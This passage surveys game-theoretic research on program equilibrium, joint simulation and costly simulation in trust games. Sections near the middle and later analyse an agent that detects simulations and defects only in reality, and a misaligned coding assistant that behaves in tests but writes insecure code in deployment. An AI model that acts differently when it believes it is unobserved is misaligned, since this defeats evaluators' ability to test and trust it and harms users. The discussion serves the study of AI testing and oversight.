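GroundedFairBot shares FairBot's flaw of cooperating with CooperateBot. In the interview, Oesterheld says it isn't obvious how bad this is. A player who knows the field might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks opponents' behavior against the second, and so on. Anyone who exploits this player's CooperateBot would lose out against the other programs. Filan replies that most things an agent meets aren't strategic at all, and that some people simply write bad programs.

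Exploiting only the naive programs is hard because GroundedFairBot would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if GroundedFairBot defected. But running the opponent against GroundedFairBot only shows how the opponent responds to the program as written, and it's unclear what it would mean to run the opponent against "the same program, except that it defects".

### Three players

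With three players, the obvious extension is to run both opponents and cooperate if both of them do. Each run then starts two more runs with probability 1 − ε, or 2(1 − ε) on average. The expected total number of runs is:

1 + 2(1 − ε) + [2(1 − ε)]² + [2(1 − ε)]³ + …

This sum is finite only if 2(1 − ε) is less than 1, so ε must be greater than 1/2. At ε = 0.6, the total is five runs, but the program ignores its opponents 60% of the time. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 more on average, and the tenth level of simulation alone would contain an average of about 613 runs.

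The programs may also never finish. A run cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it starts two more runs and finishes only if both of them do. The probability h that a run finishes therefore satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2, h is the smaller one. At ε = 0.05, a program has only about a 5% chance of ever producing an action.

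In some games one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's score and each defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program can pick one of the other two players at random, run that player's program and copy its move. If one player always defects, each of the others defects about 90% of the time at ε = 0.05, because it ran either the defector or a program that had run the defector. Cooperation is stable for ε up to 1/3.

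This works because a defection hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also construct a game in which players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. A player who defects gains 5, and the other's retaliation removes only 3 of that, so player 1 must also take 3 from the defector to make defecting unprofitable. But if player 1 runs only one program and sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

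### Making the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by controlling the random numbers. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and can choose which list to pass to the programs it runs.

Take ε = 0.05 and a list that begins 0.61, 0.32, 0.02.

1. The program looks for the first number below 0.05, which is the third. This tells it that two imaginary rounds come before its own move.
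2. It removes the first two numbers and runs all three programs, including itself, on the rest. The list now starts with 0.02, so these runs act immediately. Their actions make up round 1.
3. It goes back to the original list, removes only the first number and runs all three programs again. These runs work out round 1 for themselves and then act. Their actions make up round 2.
4. The program looks at both rounds and chooses its action.

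All of the simulated programs read the same numbers, so they all stop at the same place. They can't determine how many rounds come after theirs. The program also has access to a full history, so it can work out who defected first, whereas GroundedFairBot has access to only one earlier move.

Many of these runs are duplicates, since every later round recomputes round 1. Unless the program saves its results, its expected running time is still infinite for ε below 1/2. With saved results, it needs only three simulated runs per round, or 57 in total on average at ε = 0.05.

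The outcomes these programs can achieve depend on whether the players share their random numbers. If a public source gives every player the same list, all the programs work out the same imaginary history, and the game is equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. For this case, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes can be equilibria. If ε is small enough, the players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its score down, which is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

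This includes many unfair outcomes. For example, one player might cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. The first earns 2.4 and the second 0.8, but the second keeps cooperating because the first would otherwise always defect.

The players also have to agree on details such as the value of ε. If they choose different values, the programs still stop, but the game no longer matches a repeated game. The programs also have to be ready to punish players for using private random numbers, which would make the players' actions harder to predict. Oesterheld mentions that this is awkward for a player who needs to choose a password, because everyone else can work out a password chosen with public random numbers.

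### What simulation can't sustain

Without a public source, each program has to use its own list for all its simulations. The simulations then show how often another program defects, but not whether it will defect this time. Two programs simulating the same opponent may also get different results.

Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a game about three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects tries to run off with 14. Up to two defectors can succeed, with the lowest-numbered going first, and everyone else gets nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, and then all three get 9. One lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector.

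Suppose that pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, in a way that makes all the simulations run by any one other pirate agree with each other. Pirates 2 and 3 each predict defection with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If each hires lawyers when it predicts defection, both hire them with probability 9/16. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

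The pirates can sustain full cooperation with public random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that without them, programs that use each other's code only by running it can't do so, as long as no program runs forever as a punishment. Comparing the programs' text is more brittle than running them, but it can still sustain full cooperation in this game, because a CliqueBot-style program detects any change in pirate 1's code.

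Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's score is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and the three-player game in which player 1 has to punish the right person. In the three-player game, cooperation is stable for ε below 1/6.

Running a program more than once can also help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, and sending it doubles it. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, so player 1 can run it repeatedly. If player 1 runs it once and sends the money only after seeing a fair response, player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 runs it twice and requires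 two fair responses, the same strategy earns only about $1.69, and player 2 does best by always being fair. The example assumes that both runs are free, and charging for them would change player 1's incentives.

### Watching a simulation together

Separate simulations cause problems because the players see different things. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead gives the players a shared device that simulates their whole interaction and shows everyone the result before they act.

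One simulation isn't enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated agents act without seeing a simulation of their own, then any agent that does see one knows it isn't being simulated. It defects because its action can no longer influence anyone.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, in which the agents watch another simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run a further simulation, and the agents at that level then have to act straight away. All other agents see the results of every level below them. Only the real agents' actions count toward the scores.

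This game is equivalent to a repeated game, for the following reasons.

1. Consider a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. If the players' total scores are multiplied by 1 − p to keep them on the original scale, the round after k others has weight pᵏ(1 − p).
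2. Now change the rules so that only the last round counts, without telling the players which round is last. The probability that the last round comes after exactly k others is also pᵏ(1 − p). Every strategy therefore earns the same on average as before.
3. In the joint simulation, the deepest level finishes first, each later level sees everything before it, and only the real level counts. This is the game in step 2, with the deepest simulation as the first round.

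For example, both agents could follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until they see the other agent defect and defecting from then on. With a 1% chance of refusal, an agent that is about to act has a 1% chance of being real. A real agent that defects earns 3. If a simulated agent defects, the real agents will see the defection and both get 0. Defecting therefore earns 0.03 on average, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of refusal is at most 2/3, the same limit as for ε.

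The device also avoids the explosion in the number of runs, because each level contains only one simulation no matter how many players there are. With a 1% chance of refusal, it runs 99 simulations on average.

The equivalence also carries over the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and grim trigger can support extortion. For example, one agent can insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if it makes all of them better off.

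A known limit on the number of simulations causes a different problem. If the device never runs more than 100, an agent that has seen 100 knows it is real and defects. An agent that has seen 99 can predict this, so it has nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier level. In theory, no agent then cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Real computers have limits, so for cooperation to survive, the agents would have to be unsure where the limit is.

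### Whether the copy behaves like the original

All of these methods assume that an agent acts the same in a simulation as in reality. A program game guarantees this, apart from random numbers, because a program's only other input is its opponent's code, which is the same in both cases. A deployed agent may also have a clock, a memory, tools and an internet connection, any of which could reveal that it is in a simulation.

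Kovarik and colleagues discuss two objections to the assumption. One is that a perfect simulation may be impossible in principle, for example if consciousness can't be simulated and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. The other, a practical one, is that a capable agent might always be able to detect that it is in a simulation by running an experiment it picks at random.

Kovarik and colleagues also assume that even a simulated agent cares only about what happens in the real world. An agent that cared only about the score at its own level of simulation would defect, because it wouldn't care how the agents above it responded.

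An agent can profit from cheating even if it mistakes some simulations for reality. Suppose it always recognizes reality and defects there, but cooperates whenever it recognizes a simulation. If it mistakes a share m of simulations for reality, it also defects in those. Against GroundedFairBot with ε = 0.05, it earns 3 − 2.85m on average. If m is below about 35%, this is more than the 2 it would earn by always cooperating, so recognizing about two thirds of simulations is enough to profit.

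It would have to do much better against the joint device, because grim trigger punishes a mistake in any of the simulations. With a 1% chance of refusal and m = 5%, it has only about a 17% chance of making no mistakes, and it earns about 0.5. To earn more than 2, it would have to recognize about 99.5% of the simulations.

That calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent. If every simulation has the same flaw, such as a clock that is always wrong, an agent that notices it once will notice it every time, and can fool the counterparty as easily in 99 simulations as in one. The counterparty would do better to vary the simulations, or to make the real interaction look like one of them. Even then, the counterparty would learn nothing if the copy of the agent it was running was a fake.

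## A trust game in which checking the other agent costs something

Most work on program games treats running another agent's code as free. In practice, it takes computing power or an analyst's time, and an agent may decide that checking isn't worth it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one agent can simulate the other by giving up some of its payoff. The other can't simulate back, which avoids an infinite regress of mutual simulation.

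### Alice, Bob and the robot

Alice has $100,000 in savings. Bob's robot offers to invest the money, which would earn a $40,000 profit. Alice can trust the robot or walk away. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit, or betray her and keep her savings. The table gives Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars. The numbers come from a sequel, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 paper uses slightly different numbers.

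| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns 100 from betrayal and 20 from cooperation. If she walks away, he earns nothing. Alice therefore expects betrayal and walks away, so both miss out on the 20 they would each have earned from cooperation. Only one player is tempted to cheat, whereas both are in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

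Now Bob gives Alice access to the robot, and she can pay a cost c to simulate it before deciding. The simulation shows her exactly what the robot will do, so she trusts it if it will cooperate and walks away if it will betray her. The robot either doesn't know whether she has simulated it or can't act on that knowledge.

### Why some betrayal survives

This doesn't lead to reliable cooperation. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, Alice would trust it without simulating, to save the fee. But then Bob would send a robot that betrays her. In the only equilibrium where Alice simulates, both players randomize, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Let b be the probability that Bob's robot betrays, and s the probability that Alice simulates.

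1. Blind trust earns Alice 20(1 − b) − 100b, which is 20 − 120b.
2. Simulating earns her 20(1 − b) − c, because she walks away from a betrayer and gets 0.
3. These are equal when 100b = c, so Bob betrays with probability c/100.
4. Cooperating earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates. Betraying earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, or 100(1 − s) on average. These are equal when s = 0.8.
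5. Alice earns 20 − 1.2c on average. This is better than walking away only if c is below about 16.7.

| Cost of simulating | Bob betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 80% | 19.88 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.60 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8.00 | 20 |
| 16 | 16% | 80% | 0.80 | 20 |
| 20 | Alice walks away | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Simulating helps Alice only when it changes her decision. It saves her 100 when the robot would have betrayed her and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 100b on average. If 100b were less than c, she would stop simulating, and Bob would betray more often. If it were more than c, she would always simulate, and Bob would stop betraying. The betrayal rate therefore settles where 100b equals c, which is above zero whenever simulating has a cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the average benefit of simulating equals its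 cost in every game of this type, whenever the simulator simulates sometimes but not always.

Lowering the cost of checking from 10 to 0.1 changes Bob's behavior but not Alice's. She checks 80% of the time at either cost, because her checking rate has to balance Bob's incentives, and Bob doesn't pay the fee.

When checking costs 2, the robot betrays Alice in 2% of deals and she catches it four times out of five, so she loses her savings in 0.4% of deals. On average, she gets 2.4 less than the 20 she would get from a robot she could trust without paying to check. Checking fees account for 1.6 of that difference.

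The game also still has an equilibrium without trust. If Bob's robot betrays at least 90% of the time, a simulation that costs 2 isn't worth buying, so Alice walks away without running one. Bob then earns 0 whichever robot he sends, so he has no reason to change.

Economists studied this problem before anyone applied it to AI. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) examines what the first mover gains from being observed in the same set-up. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, including models of competing firms, even a small observation cost leaves the players with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. A follower who is sure what the leader did gains nothing by checking, and a leader who expects not to be watched has no reason to keep a commitment. The trust game avoids this outcome because Bob randomizes,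 which leaves Alice in doubt. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues extend the analysis to any two-player game with finitely many actions by giving one player an extra action, "simulate". If someone pays Alice to simulate, so that c is negative, she always does it. Bob then knows that she will see his action before she moves, so the game becomes one where he publicly commits to an action and she responds. In the trust game, he commits to cooperating. If simulation costs too much, Alice never uses it and the original game is unchanged.

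Between these extremes, an equilibrium can change abruptly only at finitely many costs, called breakpoints. Between consecutive breakpoints, the simulator's equilibrium strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly with the cost, as in the table above.

Simulation helps both players in the trust game, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that this result extends to a broader class of games, which they call generalized trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. Except in some games with ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones, as long as simulating lowers the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

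In a zero-sum game, by contrast, one player's gain is the other's loss, and simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the player being simulated. Suppose that Bob picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and Alice guesses it. Bob pays her 1 if she is right, and she pays him 1 if she is wrong. Without simulation, Alice loses 0.8 per round on average. If she can simulate him at little cost, she wins every round.

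The simulator can also be the one who loses. In the next game, Alice can simulate Bob, and her payoff is again listed first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob always does better by playing left, so Alice plays down, earning 2 while Bob earns 1. If Bob expects Alice to simulate him before she moves, he prefers to play right, because her best response is then up, which gives him 2 and her 1. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and paying Alice to simulate removes the original one. Having the option to simulate for free can therefore leave Alice worse off, even though she doesn't have to use it.

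The ability to simulate the other player can leave both players worse off. In one example, Alice proposes a joint business that would earn her and Bob 100 each. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess sends Alice to jail, so without simulation she doesn't try to guess, and the business goes ahead. If she can cheaply simulate Bob's choice of password, she can steal his share and end up with 200. Bob foresees this and refuses to take part, so neither earns the 100.

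Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. Bob chooses between a joint project like this one and a guessing game that is rigged against Alice. If simulation is free, Alice would use it to steal from Bob, so he stays away. If it is too expensive, Bob would choose the rigged game, so Alice stays away. At a cost of 101, simulating is worth it for Alice to avoid losing 150 in the rigged game, but not to gain an extra 100 by theft. Bob then chooses the joint project more than 99% of the time, and Alice simulates a quarter of the time. Bob averages about 100 and Alice about 75.

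### How hard it is to tell in advance

Simulation can help or harm, so it would be useful to predict which before introducing it. This is easy for games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs drawn at random so that no two are equal. Kovařík and colleagues show that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small but nonzero amount, a computer can find every equilibrium of such a game in time proportional to the number of cells in its payoff table. The computation is this fast because each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium.

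Games with ties can be much harder to solve. Kovařík and colleagues embed an arbitrary game in a trust game, so that finding the trust game's equilibria when simulation is available also solves the embedded game. Solving simulation games is therefore as hard in general as solving games of any kind. The number of breakpoints can also double with each extra action, so a game with 20 actions per player may have more than a million.

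They also prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every original one, so no known method stays fast for all large games. The 2024 sequel reaches a similar result for robots that use unpredictable randomness. A designer can still solve a particular small game, or show that a situation belongs to a class where the answer is known, such as trust games.

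### Randomness that Alice cannot predict

In the 2023 model, simulation reveals the robot's exact action, even if the robot chooses at random. But a robot might contain a physical source of random numbers that Alice can't reproduce. In the sequel by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice therefore learns only the probability of each action. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing those probabilities doesn't help her choose a move.

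In the trust game, this limit undoes the benefit of simulation.

1. Suppose that Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it after simulating it, since she would still expect a profit.
2. Bob can keep lowering the rate. At 85%, trusting the robot earns Alice 2 on average, which just covers a fee of 2.
3. Once she has simulated the robot, she has already spent the fee and can't get it back. She will therefore trust any robot that cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%. Bob does best by going all the way down to that rate.
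4. At 83.3%, Alice earns nothing from trusting the robot and has paid 2 to find this out. She is better off not simulating, and without simulation the only equilibrium is to walk away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, this kind of simulation adds no equilibrium that both players prefer. The result holds as long as the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. The trust game counts as such a game because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

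Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. For example, she might register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. With partial trust, both players earn 10 if the robot cooperates, and a betrayal costs Alice only 25 and earns Bob 25. The robot can't tell which level of trust she has chosen. If it cooperates less than 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time, partial trust becomes Alice's best response. That would earn Bob less, so he doesn't set the rate any lower. At 88.2%, full trust earns Alice about 5.9 before the simulation fee, so simulating can be worthwhile.

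In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always betrays. Alice either simulates the robot or partially trusts it without simulating. When simulation costs 2, Bob sends the constant betrayer 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. Their average payoffs are about 3.4 and 17.2. The overall chance of betrayal is almost 19%, compared with 2% in the same game when Alice can predict the robot's exact action. For this to work, partial trust must offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, and full trust must pay Bob well enough that he wants to keep it.

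Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose there are several possible projects, each with its own trust problem, and nothing happens unless both players choose the same one. Without simulation, both opt out. If they have different favorite projects and Bob loses enough when Alice walks away from one, simulation that uses few resources adds an equilibrium that both prefer to opting out. Alice has a reason to simulate Bob's robot because she doesn't know which project it will choose.

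Unpredictable randomness helps in the password example. A robot that generates its password at random can let Alice simulate it without revealing the password, so the business can go ahead. This means neither kind of simulation is better in every game.

### Making the robot cheaper to understand

Both papers assume that neither player controls the cost of simulation. Kovařík and colleagues note that in practice Bob could influence it. If he wants Alice's trust, he might make the robot easier to understand or pay part of her fee. If their interests are opposed, he might obscure the robot's design.

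Considering only this equilibrium of the trust game, Bob has an incentive to bring the cost of simulating his robot just below 16.7, but not to lower it further. He earns 20 at any cost below 16.7 and nothing above it. If simulating his robot costs 30, he would gain from a simpler design that brought the cost down to 16, even if the redesign cost him 15. Lowering it from 16 to 2 would raise Alice's average from 0.8 to 17.6 but leave his own at 20.

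He has a reason to go further if he worries about ending up in the equilibrium without trust. At a cost of 16, Alice walks away without checking if she thinks the chance of betrayal is at least 20%. At a cost of 2, she does so only if she thinks it is at least 90%. A low cost of checking the robot can therefore keep a much more suspicious counterparty from walking away.

Bob probably can't bring the cost of simulation down to zero by paying Alice to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues point out that she would be tempted to simulate less thoroughly and keep some of the money. He might do better to remove the robot's source of unpredictable randomness, since that randomness prevents any deal in the plain trust game. Alice would then need evidence that he had removed it.

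### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems show that certain equilibria exist, but not that real players would reach them. They also assume that after simulating, Alice does whatever is then best for her. This is why Bob can send the 83.3% robot without being rejected. If Alice could commit in advance to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time, Bob would have a reason to send a 99% robot. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply.

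A more important assumption is that the simulation is accurate. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover eliminates the advantage of moving first. A second mover who is already certain what the first mover will do treats any surprising observation as an error and ignores it.

The randomized equilibrium in the trust game tolerates some noise, because Alice is never certain. Suppose that each simulation costs 2 and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, at random. The same calculation as before shows that Bob betrays about 3.1% of the time and Alice simulates about 85% of the time. Alice's average payoff is about 16.3, and Bob's is about 19.1. If the error rate were above one in six, Bob would rather betray even if Alice always simulated.

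Errors that the robot can cause are more dangerous than random ones. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and then uses it on 10,000 real ones only if it never wrote insecure code in a test. The table shows what a misaligned assistant does if it gains only from writing insecure code in real use. The last row applies their model to one case.

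| What the assistant can recognize | Its best strategy | Chance of passing the tests | Insecure results if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks | 37% | About 10 |
| Every test and every real task | Behave in tests and write insecure code in all real tasks | 100% | 10,000 |
| No tests, and 1% of real tasks | Write insecure code only in the real tasks it recognizes | 100% | About 100 |

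If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, the tests often catch it, and they restrain it when they don't catch it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise finds that repeated testing can make even a misaligned agent behave well most of the time. The restraint is stronger if the assistant also gains something from honest work. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, if honest work is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as insecure work, its best strategy is never to write insecure code.

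More tests would make no difference in the last row, because the assistant behaves perfectly until it finds clear evidence that a task is real, such as a detail that no test could contain. Alice has the same problem if Bob's robot can recognize even a few real deals. As with any simulation, she also has to trust that the robot she ran is the one she will deal with.

The fixed cost is also a simplification. In both papers, Alice pays the same fee to check any robot, but Bob could hide a betrayal in code that is unusually expensive to analyze, so checking would cost the most for the robots she most needs to check. Alice must also either pay the full fee for a complete answer or learn nothing, whereas a real counterparty could often pay less for a less reliable check.

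## How much partial information about the other agent is enough

A check that takes little effort often gives an agent only partial information about its counterparty. The agent may learn that the counterparty will probably cooperate, that the two of them are similar, or that the counterparty is one of several possible programs. This information supports cooperation only if the check would have given a different result had the counterparty planned to defect.

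### Intentions that sometimes show

In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements. He compared straightforward maximizers, who always do what benefits them most, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they recognize as constrained maximizers. Recognition would be impossible if people were opaque. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

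The standard payoffs determine how good that judgment has to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in a population. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, it fools the constrained one with probability q. Otherwise both defect and score 0.

- A constrained maximizer earns 2rp − (1 − r)q on average.
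- A straightforward maximizer earns 3rq.
- The constrained maximizer does better if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than twice as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth are, they must be more than six times as likely.

Critics doubted that adopting a disposition could bind anyone's later choices, and Gauthier didn't specify a mechanism for this. A program game provides one, because the program a player submits determines the player's action.

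*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops the usual assumption that when one player changes its plan, the other player's action stays the same. In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other, and each must discuss the decision with its board, which may leak it. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate, meaning not sue, unless the other hears of a planned lawsuit. With standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, suing gains the firm 1, but if the plan leaks, the firm loses the 3 it would have gained from the other's cooperation. It therefore cooperates if the chance of a leak is above 1/3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

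*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) also accounts for uncertainty about whether the other player meant to cooperate. Let h be the probability that it did, and d the probability that it notices a plan to defect. Cooperating earns 3h − 1 on average and defecting earns 3h(1 − d), so cooperating is at least as good when hd ≥ 1/3. If h is 1/2, d has to be at least 2/3. If h is below 1/3, defecting earns more even when detection is certain.

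These conditions assume that the other player never wrongly suspects a cooperator. If that happens with probability f, the condition becomes h(d − f) ≥ 1/3. A player who suspects everyone catches every defector but gives nobody a reason to cooperate, because cooperators are suspected just as often.

In both papers, a player's choice depends on what it believes about leaks, whether or not the belief is true. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games played over computers, where opponents can't see their faces. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where guilt often shows. This may explain some human behavior, but a counterparty can't rely on it much, since an agent that wrongly believes others can read it may defect once it learns the truth.

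Halpern and Pass also show that if players may hold any belief about how others would react, rationality alone rules out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn −1 or 2 and defecting can earn 0 or 3. Each action's best result is better than the other's worst, so a rational player may choose either.

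*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) considers the limiting case, in which players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose. Its method repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 0 by defecting, so the method removes the two outcomes in which one player gets −1. In the remaining outcomes, both players choose the same action, so each can now guarantee itself 2 by cooperating, and the method removes mutual defection too. Fourny proves that in games without ties, at most one outcome remains, and that no other outcome would be better for everyone.

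Being able to read code doesn't guarantee this result, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

### A single score of similarity

Two agents that cannot predict each other may still be able to find out how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each program sees only one number, a measure of how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that their programs came from the same code base.

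In the simplest example, Alice and Bob each choose a threshold for their program, which cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most that threshold and defects otherwise. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both choose 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Bob keeps his threshold at 1 and Alice lowers hers.

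| Alice's threshold | Alice cooperates | Bob cooperates | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Lowering her threshold makes Alice defect more, but it also makes her program less like Bob's. At first, each percentage point by which she cooperates less reduces Bob's cooperation by half a point. Bob's cooperation adds 3 to her payoff and her own subtracts 1, so she loses overall. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works whenever cooperation gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. At 0.3, for example, both programs cooperate only 30% of the time. Thresholds of zero or below give mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

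Even one bit can be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a score of 0 or 1 can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff (0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma). The score is 0 if both players submit the two agreed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs play the agreed actions when they see 0 and punish when they see 1. The agents themselves need to know very little, but whoever computes the score has to examine both programs and report honestly.

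Such a score can also sustain unfair outcomes. Alice might always cooperate while Bob cooperates only two thirds of the time, which gives her a payoff of 1 and him about 2.33. Alice could do better by submitting a copy of Bob's program, but an arbitrary score can rate two identical programs as different and so trigger punishment. Oesterheld and colleagues rule this out with three conditions. The score must treat both players alike, no program may look more similar to another than to its own copy, and a program must be able to look very different without revealing anything else about what it will do. In symmetric games where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff.

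### Training networks to use the score

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They made the actions more complex: a network cooperated by producing outputs close to one mathematical function and defected by producing outputs close to another. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The similarity score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a range of inputs, plus noise.

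The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of about −5.26. A network gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent that ignores similarity, and it is unlikely to find the right way to use the similarity score by chance.

In the second experiment, each network first learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the score showed little difference and to defect otherwise. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two networks' scores usually differed by only about 0.04.

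The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly lost part of that cooperation in the second. Random networks also don't represent opponents trained to exploit well, so a network may learn to cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. Because the score averages over many inputs, a difference on only a few of them barely changes it, but a single important deal may depend on one of those inputs.

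### From a program to a belief

A similarity score compares the other agent with oneself. Duclaux and colleagues use a more general model, in which a program receives a belief about which program it faces from a fixed list. For each program on the list, a transparency map specifies the belief its opponent will receive, which gives a probability for every program on the list. Under full transparency, a program's belief puts 100% on the program it faces, while with no transparency, its belief is the same whichever program it faces.

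A program then needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a level of caution between 0 and 1. The program works out which candidates it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its level of caution.

Suppose Alice submits DUPOC, the program that defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, with a caution level of 0.8. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob has also submitted DUPOC, a 25% chance that he has submitted CooperateBot and a 15% chance that he has submitted DefectBot. DUPOC would cooperate with either of the first two, and their combined probability of 85% is above the caution level, so Alice's program cooperates. If Bob has submitted DefectBot, Alice loses 1. This version of DUPOC can therefore be exploited, although DUPOC can't be when it has full information about its opponent.

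Alice's program checks what each candidate would do if it were certain of facing her program. Bob's program has only a belief about hers, so it may act differently even if Alice has identified it correctly and her proof is correct.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of partial information are no better than none. A player has undetectable deviations if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but, given the belief it receives, takes whatever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomizes over programs) produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game.

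1. Take any pure equilibrium between programs. Alice's program plays action a and Bob's plays action b.
2. Let a* be Alice's best response to b in the original game. By assumption, she has another program that looks the same to Bob's program and plays a* on the belief she receives.
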